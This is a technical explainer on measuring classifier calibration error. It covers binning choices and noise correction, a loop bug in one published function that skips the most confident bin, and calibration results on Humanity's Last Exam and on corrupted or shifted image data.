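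If every image in the four-bin example has the mean confidence of its bin, ten equal-width bins also separate the four groups, and the ECE is 7.25%, the same as the MAD error. The two binning methods differ when most confidences are near 1, as they often are for modern networks. Suppose 8,000 of 10,000 test images have a confidence above 0.99. Ten equal-width bins would put all 8,000 in the last bin, along with every other image above 0.9, while bins of 100 images each would split those 8,000 among 80 bins.

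A wide bin can hide errors that cancel. Suppose a classifier labels 500 images with a confidence of 0.92 and gets 97% of them right, then labels another 500 with a confidence of 0.99 and gets 94% right. With bins of width 0.1, all 1,000 images fall in the same bin. Their mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.955, so the ECE is zero. Bins of 100 images separate the two groups and give an RMS error and a MAD error of 5%, ignoring sampling noise. Equal-width bins of 0.05 would also reveal the 5% error.

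At low confidence, equal-width bins have the opposite problem, since each may hold only a few images. With five images in a bin, the measured accuracy can only be a multiple of 20%. Such a bin has little weight in ECE, but it can determine the maximum calibration error, which Guo and colleagues also report, because that is the largest gap in any bin. If every bin holds the same number of images, the margins of error are similar. Nguyen and O'Connor point out that the standard error of a bin's accuracy is at most 0.5/√β, where β is the number of predictions in the bin. For a bin of 100, that is at most 5 percentage points. The drawback is that bins become wide where images are scarce. The 100 least confident images might range from 0.3 to 0.6 in confidence, and errors in opposite directions could cancel there too.

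With either method, the result depends on bin size. If all 400 images in the example go into one bin, the RMS error is the overall gap, 7.25%. If each image gets its own bin, every gap is c or 1 − c, and the RMS error is the square root of the Brier score, 43%. Splitting a bin can raise the estimate but never lower it. Nguyen and O'Connor call the choice of bin size a major unsolved issue, because calibration looks better than it is when bins are too large and worse when they are too small. They used 5,000 predictions per bin, 50 times as many as Hendrycks and colleagues.

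Nixon and colleagues compared recalibration methods on five image datasets and found that their ranking depended heavily on the calibration measure. The ranking changed less with the number of bins when the bins adapted to the data. They also recommend squaring the gaps between confidence and accuracy instead of taking absolute values.

*Metrics of Calibration for Probabilistic Predictions* argues for abandoning bins, because wider bins average out more noise but blur real differences. It recommends tests based on cumulative differences, which don't require choosing a bin size. These tests sort the predictions by probability and keep a running total of outcome minus prediction. The total drifts downwards over a long run of overconfident predictions.

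With equal-count bins, the RMS error can also depend on the order of the predictions when many share the same confidence. Suppose a classifier gives 200 answers a confidence of exactly 0.8, gets 160 of them right, and the answers are split into two bins of 100. If the right and wrong answers are evenly mixed in the list, both bins have an accuracy of 80% and the RMS error is zero. If the list starts with 100 right answers and the sort leaves ties in their original order, the bins have accuracies of 100% and 60%, and the RMS error is 20%. Exact ties are rare among softmax probabilities, except at a confidence of 1. In single precision, which most networks use, the softmax rounds confidence to exactly 1 once the top logit exceeds the others by more than about 17, or slightly more when there are many classes.

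### A function that skips the most confident bin

A bug in one published implementation lowers the RMS error it computes. The code appears in *Source code for pytorch_ood.utils.metrics*, part of the documentation for PyTorch-OOD, a Python library for out-of-distribution detection. The function takes a list of confidences and a list of whether each answer was right, with a default bin size of 100. It returns the RMS error by default, and can also return the MAD error or the maximum error.

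As in Nguyen and O'Connor's method, the function sorts the predictions from least to most confident, cuts them into bins of 100 and adds any leftover predictions to the last bin. It then adds up the weighted squared gaps between confidence and accuracy in a loop over `range(len(bins) - 1)`. Python's `range(n)` already stops at `n - 1`, so subtracting 1 skips the last bin, which holds the most confident predictions.

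In the four-bin example, the function adds only the first three squared gaps, which total 0.015, but still divides by all 400 images. The mean is therefore 0.00375, and the RMS error is 6.1% instead of 7.6%. The MAD error falls from 7.25% to 5.0%. The function in effect treats the 100 most confident images as perfectly calibrated, although the classifier gets ten of them wrong at 0.99 confidence. Removing the "− 1" from the loop restores the correct values.

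Omitting the last bin can never raise the result, but the size of the reduction varies. If the first three bins were perfectly calibrated and the last had a confidence of 0.99 and an accuracy of 0.79, the true RMS error would be 10%, but the function would return zero. For 100 to 199 predictions there is only one bin, so the function always returns zero, and for fewer than 100 it fails. The effect is usually small on large test sets. For example, with 10,000 images, a true RMS error of 20% and a gap of 30 points in the last bin, the function returns 19.8%.

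PyTorch-OOD credits the code to the repository for *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2021), a collection of unmodified photographs that mislead image classifiers. It is unclear whether the calibration errors in the accompanying paper leave out a bin, because its supplementary materials call the measure the "ℓ2 calibration error" and do not describe its bins. There is also no proof that the original study of outlier exposure used this loop, and the formula in its appendix includes every bin.

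Some published results look as if a top bin were missing. Han, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?*, tested four language models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions. The models write out their confidence as a percentage, and the RMS formula applies in the same way. The model o1 had a mean confidence of 93% and an accuracy of 8.0%, so its RMS error should be at least 85%, the gap between the two, but the paper reports 83%. The reported errors for o3-mini and o4-mini are also smaller than the gap between mean confidence and accuracy, by more than rounding can explain.

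Their random baseline allows a sharper check. It replaces o1's stated confidence with a random number between 0% and 100%, so that confidence has nothing to do with accuracy. If accuracy is 0.08 at every confidence, the RMS error should be

√((0.92³ + 0.08³)/3) = 0.51

The reported baseline is 45%. Leaving out the 100 most confident of 2,500 answers would give 48%. If one answer were missing from the data, the last bin would grow to 199 answers, and leaving out that bin would give 44.5%. The baselines for the other three models are also 4 to 5 points below what the full formula gives.

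This pattern fits a missing top bin but does not prove it, because the accuracy and calibration columns might cover different sets of answers. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard still reported RMS calibration errors in September 2026. It attributes its code to "Hendrycks et al., 2022" with the default settings but does not show the function.

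## What a given calibration error does and does not tell

Even a perfectly calibrated classifier almost never gets an RMS calibration error of zero on a finite test set. Suppose a bin holds 100 images and the classifier is right with probability p on each of them. The measured accuracy then varies from sample to sample with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/100), which is 5 percentage points at p = 0.5, 3 points at 0.9 and 1 point at 0.99. If the confidence is exactly p, the gap between confidence and measured accuracy is typically about that size. These gaps can't cancel across bins because the RMS error squares them. A calibrated classifier with a confidence near 0.9 on every image therefore gets an RMS error of about 3% with bins of 100 images.

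Testing on more images does not reduce the RMS error caused by noise if each bin still holds 100. With 10,000 images the result would usually fall between 2.6% and 3.4%, and with a million it would settle at 3.0%. Bins of 1,000 images would lower it to 0.9%. The ECE differs because its number of bins is fixed, so each bin holds more images as the test set grows. *AssertBench* (2025), a benchmark for language models, computes the RMS error with bins of 50, so noise alone produces a typical gap of 7 points at p = 0.5.

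### Noise matters most when calibration is good

Noise adds to the squared error. On average, the squared estimate exceeds the squared error of the binned confidences by about

a(1 − a)/m

where a is the accuracy in a bin and m is the number of images in it, averaged over all bins. (This ignores differences in confidence within a bin, which are small if the bins are narrow.) Suppose the confidence is 0.9 and the bins hold 100 images each. If accuracy is 0.7, noise raises the error only from 20% to 20.5%, but if accuracy is 0.88, it raises the error from 2% to 3.8%. Gruber and Buettner (2022), in *Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond*, found the same pattern for the ECE. Its estimate falls as the test set grows, and it falls fastest for well-calibrated classifiers.

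With bins of 100 examples, the noise term in the squared calibration error is at most 0.25/100 = 0.0025. Hendrycks and colleagues measured an error of 22.3% for their house-number classifier, and subtracting 0.0025 from its square would still leave an error of 21.7%. An error of 5% could be entirely noise, since its square is 0.0025.

The noise also depends on the accuracy a, because a(1 − a) is largest at 0.5 and shrinks towards 0 and 1. A perfectly calibrated classifier with 95% accuracy in every bin would get an RMS error of about 2.2%, and one with 70% accuracy would get about 4.6%. The same difference would appear if a single classifier's accuracy fell from 95% to 70% on blurred images and its confidence fell to match. A rise of two or three points on shifted data is therefore weak evidence that calibration has got worse.

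### Subtracting the noise

*Verified Uncertainty Calibration* recommends a correction that meteorologists developed. It subtracts an estimate of the noise from each squared gap:

√( Σᵢ (|Bᵢ|/n) × [(accᵢ − confᵢ)² − accᵢ(1 − accᵢ)/(|Bᵢ| − 1)] )

Dividing by |Bᵢ| − 1 instead of |Bᵢ| makes up for the fact that acc(1 − acc), calculated from a sample, is slightly too small on average. For the four bins of 100 images in the last section's example, the correction gives:

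| Bin | Accuracy | Squared gap | Estimated noise | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.0000 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.0025 | 0.0021 | 0.0004 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.0100 | 0.0016 | 0.0084 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.0081 | 0.0009 | 0.0072 |

The mean difference is 0.0040, so the RMS error falls from 7.6% to 6.3%. The first bin's gap of 5 points is no larger than noise would typically produce.

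*Verified Uncertainty Calibration* proves that, with the correction, the number of test examples needed for a given relative precision grows in proportion to √B rather than B, where B is the number of bins. The uncorrected estimate has a small upward bias in every bin, and these biases add up. After the correction, the remaining errors are positive in some bins and negative in others, so they largely cancel. The paper also tested both estimates on a CIFAR-10 network by drawing 1,000 random samples from 7,000 test images and comparing each estimate with the value for all 7,000. The corrected estimates were much closer, especially with small samples or many bins.

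The corrected sum can be negative, and often is for a perfectly calibrated classifier. It then has no real square root, and one can conclude only that the test found no miscalibration.

### Errors that cancel inside a bin

Binning can also understate calibration error, because errors in opposite directions can cancel inside a bin. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* proves that the binned error never exceeds the true error. For any choice of bins, the paper constructs a case in which the binned error is zero and the true error is at least 49%.

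A binned estimate of calibration error can be close to zero even when the classifier is badly calibrated. Suppose that in the bin from 0.50 to 0.51, the classifier is always right at half of the confidence values and always wrong at the other half. Accuracy in the bin is 50%, which matches the confidence, but the confidence is off by about 50 points at every value. We wouldn't expect a real network's accuracy to jump between 0 and 100% when its confidence changes by a thousandth, but a finite test set cannot rule this out. Every estimate therefore assumes that accuracy changes fairly smoothly with confidence.

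Milder cancellation may be common. The same paper applied Platt scaling to an ImageNet network and measured its calibration on 25,000 images. The error was about 2% with 15 bins and at least twice as high with more bins. But noise also adds more to the measured error as the number of bins grows. In 100 bins of 250 images, noise alone can produce an error of up to 3%, so a rise is convincing evidence of cancellation only if it remains after subtracting the noise.

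A sensible way to check the bin size is to compute the corrected error for several sizes and see whether it stays about the same.

### What an exact value would still leave out

An RMS calibration error of 10%, even if known exactly, does not show whether a classifier is overconfident or underconfident. Its confidence might be 0.9 and its accuracy 0.8, or the reverse. A hospital that sends low-confidence diagnoses to a doctor would review too few cases with an overconfident classifier and too many with an underconfident one. The difference between mean confidence and accuracy shows the direction, as long as most of the errors are in the same direction.

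An underconfident classifier's calibration error can fall when it makes more mistakes. If its confidence stays at 0.8 while its accuracy falls from 0.9 to 0.8 on blurred images, its RMS calibration error falls from 10% to zero.

Good calibration also doesn't guarantee that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Gruber and Buettner describe a correction that replaces the highest probability in every prediction with the classifier's overall accuracy and divides the rest equally among the other classes. In the four-bin example, this would give every image a confidence of 0.725. The predicted classes would stay the same and the true RMS error would be zero, but the hospital could no longer use confidence to choose which diagnoses to check.

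### Rare confident mistakes and the soft F1 score

Hendrycks and colleagues point out a related problem with very accurate classifiers. If a classifier makes few mistakes and is highly confident in everything, including the mistakes, its RMS and MAD errors will be low. They therefore also report a soft F1 score, which treats 1 − c as a degree of suspicion that an answer is wrong:

soft F1 = 2 × Σ(1 − cᵢ)mᵢ / (Σ(1 − cᵢ) + Σmᵢ)

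Here cᵢ is the confidence of answer i, and mᵢ is 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. The F1 score combines precision (the share of alarms that are real) with recall (the share of real cases that raise an alarm), and the soft version allows partial alarms. The soft score reaches its maximum of 1 when the confidence is 0 for every wrong answer and 1 for every right one.

Take two classifiers that each get 990 of 1,000 images right:

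| Classifier | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | RMS error, bins of 100 | Soft F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0% | 1% |
| B | 0.995 | 0.50 | 1.5% | 50% |

If classifier A's mistakes are spread evenly over the bins, A has a lower RMS calibration error than B. But B is more useful, because a person who checks its ten least confident answers will find all ten of its mistakes.

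However, the soft F1 score also has serious weaknesses. It can reward false probabilities. A classifier that is right 70% of the time and always gives a confidence of 0.7 has a soft F1 of 30%, but giving every answer a confidence of zero would raise it to 46%. The score also depends heavily on accuracy, which makes it hard to compare between datasets. A calibrated classifier that gives every answer the same confidence has a soft F1 equal to its error rate, so one that is right 99% of the time scores only 1%. Hendrycks and colleagues also counted outliers as mistakes in their calibration tests, and half the inputs were outliers, so mistakes were not rare.

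### The case for proper scores

Gruber and Buettner think researchers should judge recalibration with a proper score, such as the Brier score. The Brier score is an average over images, so it needs no bins and its estimate is unbiased for a test set of any size. It is also an upper bound on the squared calibration error, because the rest of the score is refinement loss, which can't be negative. Most of the usual calibration errors are lower bounds, and they do not want to rely on lower bounds in sensitive applications such as medicine.

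Their main argument is that if a correction always turns different predictions into different outputs, it leaves the refinement loss unchanged, so any change in the Brier score is a change in calibration. Temperature scaling meets this condition because anyone who knows T can reverse it. In the earlier two-class example, the classifier is right 80% of the time with a constant confidence of 0.953, and temperature scaling lowers the confidence to 0.80. The Brier score for whether each answer is right falls from 0.183 to 0.160. The difference of 0.023 is the square of 0.153, the original gap between confidence and accuracy.

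A binned estimate would understate this improvement. With 100 examples per bin, noise raises the RMS error from 15.3% to 15.8% before scaling and from zero to 4.0% afterwards, so the improvement looks like 11.8 points instead of 15.3. Comparing the squared errors avoids most of this problem, because the noise term depends on accuracy, which temperature scaling doesn't change, and so mostly cancels when one squared error is subtracted from the other.

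Gruber and Buettner saw such distortions when they applied temperature scaling and two more flexible corrections to networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, then measured the improvement on test sets of different sizes. With the usual calibration errors, the measured improvement tended to be larger on larger test sets, and on small ones calibration sometimes appeared to get worse. With the square root of the Brier score, the improvement was nearly the same at every size.

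The Brier score reflects accuracy as well as calibration, as Gruber and Buettner acknowledge. A classifier with an accuracy of 95% and a constant confidence of 0.99 has a Brier score of 0.049. A perfectly calibrated one with a constant confidence of 0.80 scores 0.160, which is more than three times as high, although lower is better. The upper bound that the Brier score gives on RMS calibration error can also be very loose. For the first classifier, the bound is √0.049, or 22%, while the true RMS calibration error is 4%.

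If distribution shift lowers accuracy from 95% to 70% and a constant confidence falls to match, the Brier score rises from 0.048 to 0.21 without any loss of calibration. A noise-corrected calibration error is therefore better for comparing calibration between datasets, although the Brier score is good for judging a temperature's effect on one dataset.

The argument about changes in the Brier score applies to the whole probability vector, but not necessarily to the confidence alone. With three or more classes, temperature scaling can reorder images by confidence, so some of the change in the right-or-wrong Brier score may come from refinement.

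Gruber and Buettner explain that the calibration part of a proper score, which researchers would ideally estimate directly, has no unbiased estimator in general. In later work cited in *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025), researchers aim instead for estimators whose bias disappears as the test set grows.

### Humanity's Last Exam

To measure RMS calibration error on Humanity's Last Exam, its creators, Scale Labs and the Center for AI Safety, prompt each language model to explain its reasoning, give a final answer and state its confidence as a percentage from 0 to 100. Another model, o3-mini, then checks the answer against the official one. The stated confidence does not come from a softmax, so it can be as low as zero. The code for the RMS error comes from *PixMix*, a 2022 paper on image classifiers. If that code omits the most confident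 bin, the true errors are slightly higher than the published ones. Sampling noise has little effect on errors this large.

If a model states the same confidence c for every question and its accuracy a is lower, its RMS error is c − a. If a model always states 90% and its accuracy rises from 5% to 45%, its error falls from 85% to 45%, even though it is no better at recognising which questions it can't answer. The highest error that overconfidence can give a model with constant confidence is 100% minus its accuracy, which it reaches by always stating 100%. The table compares this limit with results that Scale Labs reported. The GPT-4o and o1 results are from the exam's launch in early 2025, and the others are from February 2026.

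| Model | Accuracy | RMS error | Error if always certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89% | 97% |
| o1 | 8.0% | 83% | 92% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67% | 76% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4% | 46% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9% | 50% | 54% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's RMS calibration error is 39 points lower than GPT-4o's, but its accuracy is 43 points higher. Both models' errors are close to what they would be if every answer had 100% confidence. The errors of GPT-5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 are about 20 points below the equivalent figure for each model. Since the gap between mean confidence and accuracy can't exceed the RMS error, these two models' mean confidence can't have been much above 80%.

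By autumn 2026 the top model on the Scale Labs leaderboard had an accuracy of 54.8% and a calibration error of 39%. The 22 models with an accuracy below 10% had errors between 69% and 89%, while those above 30% had errors between 20% and 57%. But models of similar accuracy can have very different errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Scale Labs lists at 46.4%, had an error of 51%, while another model with an accuracy of 46.5% had an error of 20%. Five models with accuracies between 19% and 22% had errors ranging from 34% to 72%. These figures are most informative for comparing models of similar accuracy.

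The exam's creators tested each proposed question on several leading models and generally rejected it if the models could answer it, which also raised the calibration errors at launch. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 1,000 questions with a confidence of 80% and gets 200 wrong. If the exam includes only those 200, the model's accuracy is zero and its calibration error is 80%. The selection had less effect on later models, because they don't make all the same mistakes. We therefore can't infer from a high error on the exam how well calibrated a model is on ordinary questions.

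Mistakes in the official answers have a similar effect. Suppose a model always states 90% confidence and is actually right 60% of the time. If a fifth of the official answers are wrong, its measured accuracy falls to about 48%, and its calibration error rises from 30% to 42%. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse suggested that around 30% of the answers to the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. *HLE-Verified* (2026) offers a corrected version of the exam, and the Center for AI Safety released its own updated version in September 2026.

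The exam's creators interpret a high calibration error as a sign that models hallucinate, making up answers instead of admitting uncertainty. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) objects that either can occur without the other. A model that always gives a wrong answer with 0% confidence has no calibration error, while one that always gives the right answer with 0% confidence has an error of 100%.

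*ConfidenceBench* (2026) uses the Brier score instead of calibration error to evaluate the stated confidence of 15 language models on 200 private questions. This is reasonable for such a small test, since 200 questions would fill only two bins of 100. The most accurate model did not have the best score, and several models with reasonable accuracy did worse than a calibrated random baseline. Two models did better than the human tester. Larger models and more reasoning generally gave better scores, but newer models were not always better than older ones. *ConfidenceBench* also warns that a stated percentage may partly reflect how a model follows instructions or how the prompt frames the question, so the same model might have a different calibration error with a different prompt.

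## Calibration on held-out data and on shifted data with the same classes

A temperature fitted on the calibration set also works for new inputs from the same source, because their logits and accuracy are nearly the same on average. In the two-class example with T = 2.16, the top logit is 3 higher than the other, and 80% of the answers are right. With 5,000 calibration images, the standard error of the measured accuracy is 0.6 percentage points, so the fitted confidence is usually within about one percentage point of the true accuracy.

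In 2017 Guo and colleagues showed that temperature scaling works well on held-out data. They measured the ECE with 15 bins of equal width:

| Network | Data | ECE before scaling | ECE after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110 | CIFAR-100 (photographs, 100 classes) | 16.5% | 1.3% |
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet (photographs, 1,000 classes) | 5.5% | 1.9% |
| Deep averaging network | 20 News (articles, 20 topics) | 8.0% | 4.1% |

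Temperature scaling removed half of the news classifier's calibration error, leaving 4.1%. The test set had 7,528 articles, so noise probably accounts for only about one percentage point of that. The rest must be error that a single temperature cannot correct, such as opposite errors at different confidence levels. On another set of news articles, the ECE was below 1% before scaling and almost unchanged afterward.

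Most studies of shifted data also report the ECE, so their figures are not comparable with the RMS errors in the work on outlier exposure.

### When accuracy falls and confidence does not

Suppose a hospital uses the two-class classifier, with its temperature of 2.16, on images from an older scanner, and accuracy falls from 80% to 60%. The effect on calibration depends on the logits. If the top logit still leads by 3, confidence stays at 0.80, which is 20 points too high. Scaling still helps, since confidence would otherwise be 0.95, or 35 points too high. Lowering confidence to 0.60 would require a temperature of 3/ln 1.5 ≈ 7.4, which can't be determined from the clean images alone.

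If the lead shrinks to 1 on the older scanner's images, confidence falls to 1/(1 + exp(−1/2.16)) = 0.61. The model is then still nearly calibrated without refitting the temperature, although its accuracy has fallen just as far.

| Lead of the top logit | Accuracy | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 2.16 | Best T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (original scanner) | 80% | 0.95 | 0.80 | 2.16 |
| 3 | 60% | 0.95 | 0.80 | 7.4 |
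| 1 | 60% | 0.73 | 0.61 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 80% | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.72 |

In the last row, the older scanner's images have less contrast, which shrinks the logits without causing more mistakes. This makes the classifier underconfident, and temperature scaling widens the gap between its confidence and its accuracy from 7 points to 19.

A temperature above 1 lowers every confidence, so it helps on shifted data if the classifier is overconfident there, unless it lowers confidence too far. A temperature below 1 raises every confidence, so it can correct underconfidence but makes overconfidence worse. The earlier classifier with a lead of 3 had an accuracy of 98% on clean data and a fitted temperature of T = 0.77. If a shift cuts its accuracy to 60% without changing the logits, its confidence is 38 points too high with scaling and 35 points too high without, so the temperature that corrected its calibration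 on clean data adds 3 points of error on the shifted data.

### Corrupted photographs

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, ran the first large comparison of this kind. They trained a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet, and fitted the temperature on undistorted validation images. They then distorted the test images in 16 ways, such as blurring them, at five intensities each. This gave 80 distorted versions of each test set. The table shows how the ECE varied across them:

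| Data | Scaling | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 5.7% | 12.7% | 28.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Temperature | 2.2% | 4.9% | 18.0% |
| ImageNet | None | 5.7% | 10.2% | 16.4% |
| ImageNet | Temperature | 3.1% | 7.2% | 12.9% |

Temperature scaling cut the median ECE by about 60% on CIFAR-10 and about 30% on ImageNet. The median Brier score also improved, from 0.425 to 0.392 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.733 to 0.726 on ImageNet. The Brier score is a safer guide than ECE to the effect of a temperature on a single dataset.

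After temperature scaling, the ECE was still 18% or more on a quarter of the distorted versions of CIFAR-10, whereas Guo and colleagues had got it below 1% on clean CIFAR-10 images with most of their networks. Ovadia and colleagues concluded that good calibration on clean validation data does not guarantee good calibration under shift, and that calibration gets steadily worse as the shift grows.

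The verdict on temperature scaling is harsh partly because the comparison included an ensemble, which averages the probabilities of ten networks trained from different random starting points. The ensemble's upper-quartile calibration error was 11.0% on CIFAR-10 and 5.3% on ImageNet. When its networks disagree on a distorted image, their average is less confident, so the ensemble can adjust to individual images, which a fixed temperature cannot do. The benefit did not come from size alone, because a single network with twice as many filters was no better calibrated than the original under medium or heavy distortion. On CIFAR-10, however, the ensemble's lower quartile was 3.1%, slightly worse than the single scaled network's 2.2%.

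Temperature scaling gave worse results on advertising data. The network predicted whether someone would click on an advertisement. Ovadia and colleagues simulated a shift by replacing some of its categorical inputs with random values. Scaling raised the median ECE from 9.7% to 11.3% and the median NLL from 0.788 to 0.829.

The fitted temperature must have been below 1, assuming that both NLLs come from the same network. As T grows, a two-class classifier's predicted probabilities all approach 0.5, which gives an NLL of ln 2 = 0.693. The NLL is convex in 1/T and was 0.788 at T = 1, so no temperature above 1 could have raised it to 0.829. The network was therefore underconfident on ordinary data, and the correction added to its overconfidence on the shifted data. The underconfidence may be due to training for only one pass over the data, since overconfidence tends to develop late in training.

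### Newer architectures

In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues tested whether these results still held for the image classifiers of 2021. They compared several families of networks, including the Vision Transformer (ViT), which adapts an architecture designed for language, and the MLP-Mixer. Neither relies on convolutions, the sliding filters that ResNets are built on. They fitted each network's temperature on 20% of the ImageNet validation images and measured the ECE on the rest, using 100 bins with equal numbers of images.

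ViT and MLP-Mixer were among the best calibrated networks on clean images, and their calibration worsened more slowly as distortions became stronger. Both results held before and after temperature scaling. Because temperature scaling corrects general overconfidence or underconfidence, the advantage that remains afterward suggests that these networks' confidence tracks their accuracy more closely as both fall.

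Within most families, larger networks had a slightly higher ECE than smaller ones on clean images, as Guo and colleagues had found, but were better calibrated under heavy distortion. The network in a family with the lowest ECE on clean images may therefore not be the best calibrated on shifted data. Minderer and colleagues stress, however, that the differences in ECE between sizes were much smaller than the differences in accuracy.

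The amount of pretraining data explains little of this. Minderer and colleagues compared versions of one ResNet pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images. After scaling, their ECEs on clean ImageNet images were 1.85%, 1.82% and 1.85%. They suspect architecture matters more but did not isolate which part of it is responsible.

They also tested three sets of images without artificial distortions. The first was collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure, the second contains drawings, cartoons and sculptures of ImageNet classes, and the third contains photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 got them wrong. If no other network beat a given one on both accuracy and calibration on ImageNet, none did on these three sets either. More accurate networks tended to be better calibrated on these sets too. Results on the third set need the same caution as those on Humanity's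 Last Exam, because selecting for mistakes raises the measured calibration error.

Ovadia and colleagues found that good calibration on clean data does not usually carry over to shifted data, which Minderer and colleagues' result seems to contradict. The results may differ because Ovadia and colleagues mostly compared ways of correcting or training the same architecture, while Minderer and colleagues compared different architectures. A correction fitted to clean data can improve calibration on that data without changing how the network responds to blur, whereas different architectures may respond to blur differently.

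They also argue that accuracy usually matters more than calibration when choosing a network. In their example, a classifier may decline to answer for a fixed penalty, and a wrong answer carries a larger one. They compared a large ResNet with a small one whose ECE was 0.9 points lower but whose error rate was 8 points higher. The large one incurred a smaller overall penalty as long as the two declined no more than 70% of the images. This result depends on the sizes of the penalties and on confidence still separating right answers from wrong ones.

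### Satellite images under cloud

Newer networks can still fail badly. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested 16 encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of numbers called an embedding. Eight had learned from satellite or aerial images and are known as geospatial foundation models. Seven had learned from everyday photographs, and one was a baseline with random filters. The researchers kept the encoders fixed and trained a linear classifier on top of each, using four datasets of labelled satellite and aerial images. They fitted each temperature on 400 clean images, then added simulated clouds, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images at five levels of severity. Before scaling, the results included the following:

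| Condition | Mean accuracy, all 16 | ECE, satellite encoders | ECE, everyday encoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 84% | 3.4% | 3.8% |
| Motion blur, severity 3 | 66% | 17% | 7% |
| Cloud, severity 3 | 34% | 40% | 24% |
| Cloud, severity 5 | 15% | 56% | 39% |
| Sensor noise, severity 3 | 15% | 69% | 43% |

Nearly all of the error was overconfidence, so adding mean ECE to mean accuracy gives a fair estimate of mean confidence. Across the 16 encoders, estimated mean confidence is about 0.69 at cloud severity 3 and 0.65 at severity 5. Accuracy fell by 19 points between the two levels, while estimated confidence fell by only about 4. At severity 5, cloud covers the whole image and even a person might not be able to name the class, in which case a calibrated classifier would give every class a low probability.

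Temperature scaling barely changed the average ECE. At cloud severity 3, it went from 40.0% to 40.3% for the satellite encoders and from 24.1% to 25.1% for the everyday encoders. An accuracy near 80% measured on 400 images has a standard error of 2 percentage points, far less than the errors in the table, so the small size of the calibration sets does not explain them.

At cloud severity 3, scaling raised the ECE of ten encoders and lowered it for six, a split that can't be seen in the averages. The largest rise, of 6.9 points, was for Swin-Tiny, a transformer trained on everyday photographs. Before scaling, Swin-Tiny had the highest ECE of all 16 encoders on clean images, at 6.4%, but the lowest at cloud severity 3, at 9%. This would make sense if it was underconfident on clean images, because its accuracy could then fall more than its confidence under cloud and still leave a smaller gap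 between them than in the other encoders. The fitted temperature would then have been below 1, and scaling would have raised Swin-Tiny's confidence, which corrected the underconfidence on clean images but increased the calibration error under cloud.

Lehmann and colleagues found that calibration on clean images was almost useless for choosing an encoder that would be well calibrated under cloud. Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and about 0 if they are unrelated, was 0.07 between the ECE rankings on clean images and at cloud severity 3. Noise is probably part of the reason, because the clean ECEs were all within 4.4 points of each other and three of the four test sets had only about 1,000 images. But the ranking by accuracy on clean images did not predict the ECE ranking under cloud much better, with a τ of 0.27.

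The architectures that did well for Minderer and colleagues had no clear advantage here either. At sensor noise severity 3, ECE was 43% for the larger of two ViTs, 59% for the smaller, 44% for a ResNet-50 and 28% for ConvNeXt, a convolutional network. The comparison is loose, because these encoders differed in size and training, and because Minderer and colleagues fully fine-tuned most of their networks instead of training only a linear classifier on top.

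### Why the NLL can improve while the ECE gets worse

At cloud severity 5, temperature scaling raised the ECE by about 1 point and lowered the NLL, a proper score, by 0.31, averaged over the 16 encoders. Nearly all of the drop in NLL came from one encoder, Prithvi, whose NLL fell by 4.9. The average change in NLL for the other 15 was −0.006.

The NLL of a very confident mistake is roughly the wrong class's logit minus the right class's, divided by T. If the difference is 20, the NLL falls from 20 at T = 1 to 10 at T = 2. But the confidence is still 0.99995 at T = 2, so the prediction would mislead users just as before. The ECE barely changes, because it compares confidence with accuracy.

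Prithvi's ECE fell by only 5.7 points, from 70% to about 64%. The average Brier score, which one encoder's extreme logits can't dominate, rose slightly, as did the average ECE. A lower NLL on heavily shifted data can therefore mean just that the worst mistakes are less extreme, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is also worth checking.

### Why confidence may stay high

To look for an explanation, Lehmann and colleagues compared how the embeddings of a set of images were arranged before and after corruption, using a similarity score that is 1 if the arrangement stays the same. The average score was 0.82 for the satellite encoders and 0.61 for the everyday ones, although accuracy fell about as much for both groups. If corruption hardly changes the embeddings, the linear classifier's confidence is unlikely to fall much.

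Across encoders, higher similarity went with a larger rise in ECE in all 15 combinations of corruption and severity, but the correlation was statistically significant in only six. The satellite encoder Panopticon was a clear exception, with a similarity of 0.79 but the smallest share of confident mistakes on strongly affected images. The explanation is plausible, but Lehmann and colleagues present it only as a hypothesis. Satellite encoders and encoders for everyday photographs also differ in architecture, size and training methods. For example, the latter often train on blurred or recoloured copies of their images, which might prepare them for corruption.

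The overconfidence also made mistakes harder to find. On clean images, dropping the least confident 10% of predictions raised accuracy on the rest. This gain shrank to nothing as the corruption grew, and for a few encoders it became slightly negative. With images this corrupted, a hospital would gain nothing from sending the model's least confident cases to a doctor. Temperature scaling would hardly help, because it only slightly changes which predictions have the lowest confidence.

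These experiments used simulated corruptions and fixed encoders. Real clouds and fully retrained networks might give different results.

### Graph networks, which often start out underconfident

A graph neural network classifies the nodes of a graph, such as papers linked by citations, partly from the features of their neighbours. *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (Bahi, 2026) cites earlier work showing that these networks, unlike most image classifiers, are often underconfident on data like their training data. It then derives the conditions under which a shift makes a simple graph neural network overconfident.

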